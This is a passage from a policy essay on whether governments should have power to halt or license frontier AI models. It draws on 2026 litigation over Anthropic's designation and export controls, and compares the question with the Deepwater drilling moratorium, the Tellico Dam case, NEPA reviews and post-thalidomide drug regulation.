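The courts disagree about motive, but they were judging different measures. The Washington case concerned a ban on Claude in the department's own systems and in contractors' work for it, which a failed negotiation could plausibly explain. A failed negotiation does not explain why Hegseth told contractors to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military, which was part of what Lin struck down. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended the designation on the grounds that a supplier of critical military AI should not reserve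 control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That is a good reason for the department to change suppliers, but a weak reason to make contractors stop using Claude in their other work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the designation upheld in September remained in force.

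The September ruling should worry anyone drafting a veto law. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reading, the government could designate a software company merely because the company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If Congress let officials halt any model that posed an "unacceptable risk", courts might read those words just as broadly.

### Why the June order reached only one company

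Critics of the June controls complained that Commerce had singled out Anthropic, even though weaker models from its rivals could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, warned against "political favoritism". Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon makes it reasonable to suspect favoritism.

Other facts suggest that the order was not part of a vendetta. Mythos may have been more capable than any rival's model, as officials claimed. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI also held back a model at the government's request. Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days. Lin's ruling does not settle the question, because it concerns the actions of February and March.

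The record shows that the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic unequally, but not that it had a political motive. OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a request and then a letter threatening criminal penalties. The Commerce Department had published no standard for when a model is too dangerous, so outsiders could not check whether the difference was fair.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

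Officials can avoid accusations of favouritism by halting a whole industry, but then they stop many operators who have done nothing wrong. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose vessels supplied the rigs, sued on 7 June. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the suspension 15 days later, in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. He found that the government had neither explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an imminent danger nor justified the 500-foot line. Its report also implied that outside engineers had endorsed the suspension, but the draft they reviewed proposed a narrower one.

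On 12 July Salazar withdrew the order and issued another that would run until 30 November. It covered mostly the same rigs, but he defined it by the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth and supported it with more evidence about blowout preventers and the industry's ability to contain a spill. He lifted this second suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. Feldman held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had applied only to the May order. The lawsuit made the government give better reasons but did little to get the rigs working again.

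Estimates of the job losses varied widely. An internal Interior Department analysis put them at about 23,000. The economist Joseph Mason, in a study for an industry-backed group, predicted about 8,000 in the Gulf region and 12,000 nationally. A government review that September estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 in the region, partly because rig owners had kept most of their crews. All of these were projections from assumed cuts in spending, not counts of people who had lost their jobs.

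Joseph Aldy, an economist who had worked in the Obama White House, later examined employment records and found that employment and wages rose in Louisiana's oil-dependent coastal parishes compared with similar places elsewhere. His data can't separate the moratorium's effect from that of the clean-up, which employed thousands of people, so the halt may still have eliminated some jobs. But the result doesn't support the larger predictions of job losses.

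The department did not approve a well of the kind it had halted until 28 February 2011, four and a half months after the suspension ended. Companies called this a de facto moratorium, and Feldman ordered the department to decide on several delayed applications. The department replied that operators first had to show they could contain a blowout, and the industry's new containment equipment was not ready until that February. Some of the delay therefore came from a safety requirement, but idle rigs cost companies as much as they would have under a ban.

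### Rules may favour large developers

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He warned that executives who asked for AI regulation stood to profit from it, because it would protect a cartel of approved companies from startups and open-source competitors. If, for example, testing, paperwork and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, raises the same concern about a veto, warning that only a few models might get through. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

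Some evidence comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with advertising and other tools. In the week after the EU's GDPR took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent and were more likely to drop small ones, which made the market about 17 percent more concentrated. The effect had faded by the end of the year.

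Supporters of a veto reply that legislators can exempt small companies, and both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act set revenue thresholds. Such exemptions largely answer the complaint about costs but create a safety problem, because a well-funded newcomer could release a dangerous model before earning any revenue.

The June controls restricted one of the largest developers, but they favoured well-connected customers. Officials chose who regained access to Mythos 5 first, while small firms such as Legion had to wait for Fable 5's general return. A rule that restored everyone's access at the same time would have avoided this.

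### Attackers could use the switch

A mechanism that can turn off a model for everyone would be valuable to a hostile state or a blackmailer. Whoever controlled it could cut hospitals, banks and software companies off from the model at once. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would itself cause a catastrophe, and dismisses the scenarios behind the Kill Switch Act as science fiction.

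Wiretapping systems are a precedent for outsiders exploiting a capability built for the authorities. Telephone networks contain equipment that lets the police listen to suspects' calls. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used this function at Vodafone Greece to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into US phone companies and copied information gathered for court-ordered surveillance.

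The comparison is weaker for hosted models, because their developers can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June. The Kill Switch Act would leave shutdowns to the company's own engineers, so it would create little new for an intruder to steal. The objection would be much stronger against a remote control held by a government agency, particularly if that control were connected to several developers.

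A forged order is the more realistic danger. The first demand in June reportedly reached Anthropic by telephone, and an impostor would probably call too. Requiring a digital signature on each order, and having company staff confirm it by calling a known number, would protect against forgery with little effort.

### Rivals may gain from a halt

In a 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. The argument against a veto is that a halted developer loses customers, perhaps engineers, and revenue it would have spent on its next model, while foreign developers keep working. If one of them then develops the same dangerous ability, the halt has only changed who has it first. The researcher Gary Marcus had expected the United States and China to tie in the AI race, but he told AFP in June that the Trump administration had tripped up the American effort "from behind".

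The longer a halt lasts, the more it sets a country back. If a country leads by six months, an 18-day halt uses up at most a tenth of that lead, and less if the developer keeps working on its next model. Anthropic could keep doing that work in June, although its foreign staff could not use the two halted models. A permit that took 90 days for every new model would be far more serious. Rival governments also restrain their own developers. China, for example, checks models before release.

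Some former security officials reject the idea that government pressure helps a country compete. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former officials told the Washington court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's edge in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

The competition argument seems most convincing when applied to foreign customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* points out that countries which see Washington cut off access have a strong reason to build their own models or find other suppliers. But that problem arose largely because the June controls targeted foreigners. A halt order that also applied to Americans and gave a technical reason would be less alarming to foreign customers, such as a hospital in Canada.

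### Which safeguards would have mattered in June

Officials would still have discretion without a veto. In 2026 the government used procurement law and export controls against Anthropic, though Congress had written neither for this purpose. Supporters of a veto want to replace this improvisation with rules. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Perez).

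A published standard would probably have made the biggest difference. If the law had allowed a halt only when a bypass gave attackers something they could not get from other available models, Amazon's report would not have been enough on its own. Commerce would have needed evidence that the technique gave access to the stronger abilities the filter was meant to block. Under a vaguer standard, such as a risk to national security, the outcome would have been the same.

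Someone has to apply a standard, so supporters also want findings from a third party. An independent laboratory could have repeated Amazon's experiment on Fable 5 and rival models within a few days. Anthropic's own tests and Katie Moussouris's reading of the report suggest that the result would have favoured the company. A government assessment done in private is not enough. The head of BIS pointed to CAISI's role in assessing risks, but outsiders cannot check what CAISI told Commerce.

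Requiring only written reasons would have changed less. Having to justify the order's worldwide reach might have embarrassed officials into narrowing it, but Salazar's second moratorium shows that a determined department can write better reasons and keep the halt.

The effect of a time limit depends on its length. Under a 14-day limit, the order would have expired on 26 June, when Commerce was already easing the controls on Mythos 5, and Fable 5 would have returned only a few days sooner. A limit of three or seven days would have forced Commerce to justify a renewal while the talks were stalled. Commerce could still have renewed the order, unless the law also required new evidence.

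Courts would have had trouble acting in time:

| Case | Request to the court | Decision | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling moratorium | 7 June 2010 | 22 June 2010 | 15 | Halt blocked, then reissued |
| Anthropic in California | 9 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 17 | Designation blocked |
| Anthropic in Washington | 11 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 28 | Designation left in force |

The June controls lasted 18 days, so even the faster courts would have ruled near the end of that period. The Washington court might also have sided with the government. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the military's needs during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An appeal would help only if the law required a ruling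 within a few days and specified what the government had to prove.

If Congress passed a careful veto law but left export controls as they are, officials in a hurry could bypass all of these safeguards by sending another letter like Lutnick's. To prevent this, the law would have to make its own procedure the only way to halt a model on safety grounds, which the Kill Switch Act does not do.

### Who opposes a veto, and who changed sides

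Few critics of the June order reject every government power to stop a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the decision was impulsive. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a technology think tank, said a functioning administration would have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release. Sam Altman accepted safety testing of GPT-5.6 but did not want officials choosing his customers. These critics could support a veto with good rules.

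Andreessen's 2023 essay leaves little room for a government veto, since he expected large companies to capture any regulator the government created. *Fable's Return and Fallout* leaves more room. It questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, but asks for a stable and predictable process if they do.

Several people changed their positions during 2026. Dario Amodei, who had preferred disclosure laws, came to support a power to block releases. Andreessen and David Sacks, who had fought AI regulation, defended the June order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, was among those who accused such defenders of intellectual dishonesty, because they had fiercely attacked regulation under President Biden. A person could consistently oppose general licensing and support an emergency order against one dangerous model. But people who opposed licensing because they didn't trust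 officials with discretion had more reason to object in June, when Commerce acted with almost no rules.

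## What the record of protective statutes shows about blocked projects

American officials and courts have used environmental and drug laws to stop projects for decades, so the record of these laws is the best evidence on how often such powers block worthwhile projects. The evidence is incomplete because nobody keeps a list of blocked projects sorted by whether they would have done more good than harm. Researchers can count refusals, lawsuits and months of delay, but they have only occasionally worked out what a stopped project was worth.

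### How errors add up over several reviews

Suppose a project needs approval from five reviewers who make mistakes independently. Each passes a good project 90 percent of the time and catches a bad one half the time. Good projects then pass all five reviews $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, of the time, and at least one reviewer stops a bad project $1-0.5^5$, or 97 percent, of the time.

Starting with 100 good and 100 bad projects, the reviews would work like this:

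| Review | Good projects it stops | Bad projects it stops | Good projects left | Bad projects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 81 | 25 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 12.5 | 72.9 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 65.6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 59 | 3.1 |

Starting with the fourth, each review stops more good projects than bad ones. If stopping a good project does as much harm as letting a bad one through, three reviews are enough. If letting a bad one through does ten times as much harm, even a fifth review is worthwhile. The mix of projects also matters. With 900 good projects and 100 bad ones, the first review would stop 90 good projects and 50 bad ones.

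Real reviewers are rarely independent. If all five read the same study and reason the same way, 90 percent of good projects survive and half the bad ones get through, just as with a single review, and the last four reviews add only delay. If the last four reviewers copy the first half the time and judge independently otherwise, about 75 percent of good projects survive and 73 percent of bad ones are blocked.

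The worst case is probably five specialists who each look for a different fault. Only the fisheries reviewer can catch a project whose one fault is that it kills fish, so half of those projects get through. But any of the five can mistakenly refuse a good project, so only 59 percent of good projects get through.

A right to resubmit helps good projects a lot. If applicants can resubmit once at each stage and get a fresh decision, 95 percent of good projects survive and reviewers still stop 76 percent of bad ones.

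The 10 percent refusal rate is invented, and federal environmental reviewers seem to refuse far less often than that.

### Tellico Dam and the snail darter

The best-known American example of a law stopping a project is the Tellico Dam. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began the project in 1967. It wanted to turn part of the Little Tennessee River into a lake more than 30 miles long, mainly to encourage development along the shore. Opponents first sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and a court stopped the work for 21 months, until TVA had written an adequate environmental impact statement.

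In 1973 David Etnier, a fish specialist at the University of Tennessee, found a three-inch fish called the snail darter in the stretch of river that the lake would cover. About four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. Section 7 required every federal agency to ensure that its actions did not jeopardise an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. The Act also let anyone sue to enforce it.

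The Interior Department listed the fish as endangered in October 1975 at the request of the dam's opponents. TVA searched more than 60 other rivers and streams and found no snail darters. It moved some of the fish to the nearby Hiwassee River, but the department was not convinced they would survive there.

The opponents, including local residents and a regional association of biologists, sued in February 1976. The trial judge accepted that the dam would probably endanger the fish's survival but refused to stop a project that was about 80 percent complete and that Congress was still funding. An appeals court reversed him and halted the dam in January 1977. By February, TVA had committed about $103 million and needed another $13 million to $19 million to finish, according to *The Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam Project* (1977), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

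In June 1978, in *TVA v. Hill*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the halt by six votes to three. A 1966 law had required agencies to protect species only as far as was "practicable" and consistent with their main purposes. Congress left that qualification out of the 1973 Endangered Species Act, and the majority concluded that Congress meant to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost". The dissenters thought the Act could not reasonably apply to a project already well under way.

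TVA's defenders said that the loss of so much public money would greatly outweigh the loss of the fish. The majority replied that Congress regarded the value of a species as "incalculable", and that courts had no authority to weigh one loss against the other anyway. It also rejected the argument that Congress had implicitly exempted the dam by continuing to fund it.

### The exemption committee and the override

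Congress amended the Act within months and created the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad". Six senior federal officials had one vote each, and the affected state or states had one vote between them. The committee could exempt a project if five of its seven members agreed that there was no reasonable and prudent alternative, that the project was in the public interest, and that its benefits "clearly outweigh" those of alternatives that would save the species. Congress gave the committee 90 days to rule on Tellico and on Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming that threatened a resting place of the whooping crane.

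On 23 January 1979, the committee voted unanimously to exempt Grayrocks but not Tellico. It exempted Grayrocks on conditions that the parties to a lawsuit had already negotiated, including limits on water use and a $7.5 million fund for the cranes' habitat, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979).

The dam's supporters then attached an exemption to a spending bill. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, records that the Senate removed it in July by 53 votes to 45. The Senate accepted it on 10 September by 48 to 44, according to *Endangered Species* (1979), a vote record kept by the environmental group LCV. President Carter's administration opposed the exemption, but he signed the U.S. Congress's bill, the *Energy and Water Development Appropriation Act, 1980* (1979). TVA closed the dam's gates that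 November.

### Whether the dam was worth finishing

By 1979 the money already spent was gone whether or not TVA finished the dam. The committee's staff therefore compared the remaining costs with the future benefits, and did the same for a plan to remove the earthen part of the dam and develop the valley around a free-flowing river. The figures, in millions of dollars a year, come from a staff report published with the meeting's transcript by the Department of the Interior (1979):

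| | Reservoir | River development |
|---|---|---|
| Measured benefits | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Remaining capital costs and land | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Net benefit | −0.7 | −1.1 |

Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, said the project was 95 percent complete and that even finishing it "doesn't pay". The river plan would have lost slightly more, but TVA could also have sold the land.

The result depends heavily on how that land is valued. The staff thought it could sell for about $40 million and counted 10 percent of that, or $4 million, as a yearly cost. At 8 percent, the yearly cost would have been $3.2 million and the reservoir would have roughly broken even. The staff put no price on the snail darter or on more than 200 archaeological sites, many of which the lake would cover, and they counted the value of the trout fishing only in part. Counting these in full would have made the dam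 look worse. Including local jobs would have made it look better, although TVA expected the river plan to create more jobs in total.

TVA's original case had relied on generous accounting. Its 1968 study counted $8.1 million in benefits from employment and $1.6 million from higher land values, according to a comparison on a San José State University page. The committee's staff counted neither, because they thought that the land gains mostly repeated benefits already counted under recreation and navigation, and that jobs in one valley were a regional rather than national benefit.

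Tellico is therefore a poor example of a good project lost to a protective law, because the dam was probably not net-beneficial and the law only delayed it. But the Supreme Court would have had to stop even an excellent dam, because the Act did not let it weigh a dam's merits. Officials discovered how weak Tellico's economic case was by applying a balancing test that Congress had added to the absolute ban.

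The snail darter also survived the dam. EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* says that people relocated the fish and the government later reclassified it from endangered to threatened. Biologists found other populations in the 1980s, and the government took the fish off the protected list in 2022. The court had ruled in 1978 on the premise that the dam would wipe out the known population or destroy its habitat. That premise was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but the danger to the species turned out to be smaller.

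In January 2025 a team including Thomas Near, a fish specialist at Yale, argued that the snail darter was never a separate species but an eastern population of the stargazing darter, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Tiny Endangered Fish Delayed a Dam's Construction in the 1970s*. Near has suggested that a wish to stop the dam influenced the original classification. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who won the case, disliked the coverage and took Near's remark as an accusation that Etnier had falsified the classification, according to Montana Public Radio.

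The finding might not have changed the outcome. Legal Planet's *What is a species?* (2025) points out that the Act can also protect subspecies and distinct populations, so the fish might still have qualified for protection.

### How often the Endangered Species Act stops a project

Outright refusals are very rare. When a federal agency's project may affect a protected species, the agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or its marine counterpart. Malcom and Li's *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (2015) covers the Fish and Wildlife Service's consultations from 2008 to 2015. There were 81,461 informal consultations, with a median length of 13 days, and 6,829 formal ones, with a median of 62 days, according to Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles*. Only two consultations ended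 in a finding that a project would jeopardise a species, and the study found that no project was stopped.

Both researchers worked for Defenders of Wildlife, an advocacy group that worries the service has become too lenient. The group says the service found jeopardy more often in earlier decades, but that 99.9 percent of projects still went ahead with limited changes.

The Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against environmental regulation, replied that a law can be burdensome without stopping anything. *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing regarding their economic impacts*, a letter about the study, makes a similar objection. The objection is fair, because a developer who moves a road to avoid a habitat may lose a lot of money, and one who expects trouble may never apply. The consultation data are good evidence that final vetoes are rare, but they can't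 show how many good projects became smaller, more expensive or unattractive.

Exemptions are rarer still. The committee granted one in 1979 and one in 1992, then none until 31 March 2026, when it exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the exemption necessary for national security. Under the Act, the committee "shall" grant an exemption in such a case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The meeting, including the vote, took less than 15 minutes, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026).

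Hegseth argued that lawsuits threatened to halt production. In 2024 a court did strike down the official assessment that allowed drilling to continue, but it delayed the effect of its ruling, and regulators replaced the assessment before the ruling took effect. Earthjustice, which opposed the exemption, says in *'Extinction Committee' Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that no permit had been refused because of the Act. Regulators had let drilling continue with measures to keep ships from hitting Rice's whales, of which they estimated 51 remained.

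### What the National Environmental Policy Act delays

NEPA requires a study but doesn't forbid the harm, so it mostly delays projects, as it did for 21 months at Tellico.

Most NEPA reviews are short, but full environmental impact statements often take years. The White House Council on Environmental Quality has estimated that about 95 percent of federal decisions under NEPA fall into exempt categories and that fewer than 1 percent need a full statement. In a 2020 report, the council examined 1,276 full statements from 2010 to 2018 and found that they took a median of 3.5 years and an average of 4.5 years. A quarter took more than six years.

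Estimates of how often people sue depend on what researchers count. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (John Ruple and Kayla Race, 2020) estimates that opponents challenge about one decision in 450. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson, 2023) covers only 355 major projects with completed impact statements, and reports lawsuits against 28 percent of them. The two results are compatible because the first includes thousands of minor decisions that nobody would bother to fight. The second is the better guide for something as large and controversial as a frontier model.

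In *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants faster permitting, examined 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Advocacy groups brought 72 percent of them, and ten organisations brought about a third. Agencies won about 80 percent, but an average of 4.2 years passed between the environmental review and the end of the case.

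If agencies win most NEPA lawsuits, many of the suits may be weak. Agencies may also be writing enormous studies to protect themselves, which delays projects before anyone sues. In either case, the win rate doesn't measure whether the projects were good, because a judge in a NEPA case decides only whether the agency studied the effects properly.

Clean-energy projects are the most awkward examples, because a law meant to protect the environment can delay a replacement for fossil fuels. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and 38 percent of the wind projects in their sample. But these projects were unusual because they needed a full federal review. David Adelman (2023), in *Permitting Reform's False Choice*, found that fewer than 5 percent of wind and solar projects needed one, mostly because developers build on private land.

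Other obstacles affect many more projects. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed wind and solar developers and found that they had cancelled about a third of their siting applications over five years. The leading causes were local zoning rules, trouble connecting to the grid and community opposition. Ruple and two colleagues reported in 2022 that federal reviews often stall because agencies lack staff or are waiting for information from the applicant.

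Several causes combined to delay the SunZia power line, which carries wind power from New Mexico towards Arizona. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and started building in 2023. Federal review took years, the military objected to the route near a missile range, and New Mexico's regulators rejected an application in 2018. Abolishing NEPA would not have removed the last two obstacles.

Congress and the Supreme Court have both tried to speed up environmental reviews. A 2023 law set deadlines of two years for a full impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, and allowed a project's sponsor to sue an agency that missed them.

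In May 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The regulator had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court threw out its approval of the railway because the statement said too little about the drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects they don't regulate, and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of a review. It added that a flawed study does not automatically justify cancelling an approval.

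The ruling should weaken lawsuits that rely on minor omissions, though it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on delays. It also makes agencies harder to challenge when they have missed something important. The railway was approved in December 2021, so even this successful defence took almost three and a half years.

### Drug approval after thalidomide

Drug regulation provides better evidence about lost benefits, because economists can compare the number of new medicines before and after a change in the law.

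A 1938 American law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected to its safety. In 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence was inadequate and repeatedly demanded more. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, but relatively few in the United States. The law barely controlled drug testing, and Merrell had sent samples to more than a thousand doctors, nominally for testing. The American victims included children whose mothers had received these samples.

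Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it. The choice of reform was odd, since thalidomide's problem was safety rather than effectiveness, and the old law had kept it off the market. But the old law had worked only because Kelsey kept finding reasons to object before the review deadline passed.

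Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated how the 1962 drug law affected patients in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The number of genuinely new drugs fell from more than 40 a year in the decade before 1962 to about 16 a year afterwards. He used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared under the old rules, and attributed essentially the whole decline to the new law. He also looked for a benefit, reasoning that if many of the earlier drugs had been useless, doctors would have stopped prescribing them as they gained experience. He found little sign of this. He concluded that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines would.

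Critics found several problems with Peltzman's estimate. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. A count of new drugs treats a minor sedative and a cure for leukaemia as equal. Doctors also seem to have been worse judges of drugs than Peltzman assumed. The FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products it had approved before 1962 and found about 30 percent of them ineffective.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated more lightly. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had other causes, but the law may have roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also tightened its safety checks after thalidomide,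 but Peltzman's critics still have to accept that the law had a substantial cost.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat estimated how strict drug approval should be by weighing the harm to patients from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one. The conventional standard for a drug trial gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work. They put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and at 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which usually progresses slowly. By these estimates, the conventional standard is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

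Deadlines have also had mixed results. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to finish reviews by target dates. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. The same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If Carpenter is right, a deadline can save lives overall and still lead some reviewers to make bad decisions.

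### Which design choices carry over to frontier models

These laws differ in ways that would matter for a permit or halt power over AI:

| Design choice | Endangered Species Act | NEPA | Drug law since 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Ban on jeopardising a species | Study of effects | Benefits against risks |
| Who usually sues | Environmental groups and project sponsors | Mostly advocacy groups | Mostly the applicant |
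| Way around it | Exemption committee | Exempt categories of minor projects | Emergency authorisation |
| Time limit | 90 days for formal consultation, with extensions | Two years for a full statement | Target dates |
| If officials do nothing | Project waits | Project waits | Drug stays off the market |

An absolute rule that forbade any model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon would stop such a model even if it also helped thousands of laboratories develop vaccines. A balancing test avoids this, but Tellico shows how easily a sponsor can inflate the benefits, so an AI regulator would need its own economists to check the developer's figures.

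The exemption committee's question about alternatives may be the most useful thing to copy. A regulator could ask whether stronger filters or limiting release to vetted users would provide most of the benefit with much less danger. The Grayrocks project went ahead on similar terms.

The comparison with endangered species fails for hosted models because a developer can withdraw one and offer it again later, while extinction is permanent. Publishing a model's weights is closer to extinction because the developer can't recall the copies, so an absolute rule would be easier to defend for published weights.

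Citizens had to sue TVA, a government agency, to make it obey the Act. A right to sue could similarly force an AI regulator to deal with a danger it preferred to ignore. But almost anyone can claim that a widely used model affects them, and a company could gain by keeping a competitor's model off the market for a few months. It would be safer to let outsiders ask a court to set a deadline for the regulator's decision, without automatically suspending the model while the case continues.

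The Gulf exemption shows how much the rules of court access matter. A court dismissed an existing challenge to the drilling assessment because the exemption had made it moot, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026). Another court dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself because the plaintiffs had to file in an appeals court. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) says that environmental groups then withdrew their appeals-court petitions, leaving oil and gas interests to argue in January 2027 over whether the committee can attach conditions to an exemption.

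**Exemptions.** The committee used published criteria, a staff analysis and a recorded vote in 1979, but one official's declaration was enough in 2026. AI exemptions are more likely to resemble the 2026 one, because the Pentagon is both a major customer for frontier models and the department that would declare a security need. An AI law could require written findings and an expiry date even for security exemptions, and send secret details to a court or a congressional committee.

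Congress can also override a law, as it did for the Tellico Dam, but it did so 15 months after the Supreme Court's ruling. A frontier model would probably be out of date after a delay that long.

**Deadlines.** Reviews that are fast by the standards of environmental law would be slow for AI. A formal consultation with a median length of 62 days would use up about a third of a six-month lead over a rival, and a two-year impact statement would take four times as long as the lead itself. An AI regulator would need to decide within weeks. The evidence from drug regulation suggests that such a deadline should come with money for more reviewers and a check on whether decisions made in the last few days before it turn out worse.

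Protective statutes differ in what happens when officials fail to act. If a tired or overworked reviewer didn't act, the 1938 law let the drug through, while the 1962 law keeps it out. The exemption committee's staff explained that the Grayrocks dam would be exempted automatically if the committee took no action. For AI, the default could depend on whether the release is reversible. If the regulator missed its deadline, a developer could offer a hosted model but would still have to wait before publishing the weights. Perez's proposal that emergency halts expire unless officials renew them would likewise put the burden of acting on the government.

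The drug studies apply least well to AI. A cancer patient who takes a risky drug stands to gain from it, but a person harmed by a cyberattack may never have used the model involved. Drug studies can also draw on data from thousands of similar patients, while there are too few frontier models to estimate how often a regulator approves bad ones or refuses good ones. Merrell's thalidomide samples are one close parallel. The law controlled sales but hardly touched testing, which left people exposed. A permit for public release would similarly miss a model that a developer is still testing.

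Successive reviews would also work differently for AI models than for dams. A federal agency, several states and the EU might all examine the same model, but they would rely on similar tests and much of the same evidence from the developer, so they could all make the same mistake. A refusal by one of them would usually close only one market, whereas any one of the agencies reviewing a dam can stop it altogether. The exception is a large market whose rules a developer cannot easily apply to only some users. In June, for example, an order about foreigners also cut off Americans' access to Anthropic's models.

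## When a halt protects one group at another's expense

The staff who evaluated the Tellico Dam added up its costs and benefits for the whole country, regardless of who bore them. TVA had bought land for the project from more than 300 families, who could not refuse to sell. Decisions to release or halt an AI system can divide people in the same way, because they often help one group and harm another.

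### Adding up gains and losses

Economists usually handle such conflicts with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so. Kaldor thought economists could judge whether a change passed, but politicians should decide whether to compensate the losers.

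Suppose an AI system gives a million people $50 each and costs a thousand people $20,000 each. The gains total $50 million and the losses $20 million, so the system passes a cost-benefit test by $30 million. Taking $20 from each winner would fully compensate every loser and still leave each winner $30 better off.

Supporters of the test point out that almost every public decision hurts somebody, so a government that acted only with everyone's consent could never build a railway. If it approves many projects that pass the test, the people who lose from one will often gain from others. People who face a $20,000 loss will hire a lawyer, while hardly anyone attends a hearing to defend a $50 gain, and the test counts those small gains too.

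The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody is worse off and the change is easy to justify without the test. If they don't, the fact that they could have doesn't help the losers. Counting in dollars also ignores how much a dollar matters to different people. If the losers are so poor that a dollar matters more than 2.5 times as much to them as to the winners, their $20 million loss outweighs the winners' $50 million gain.

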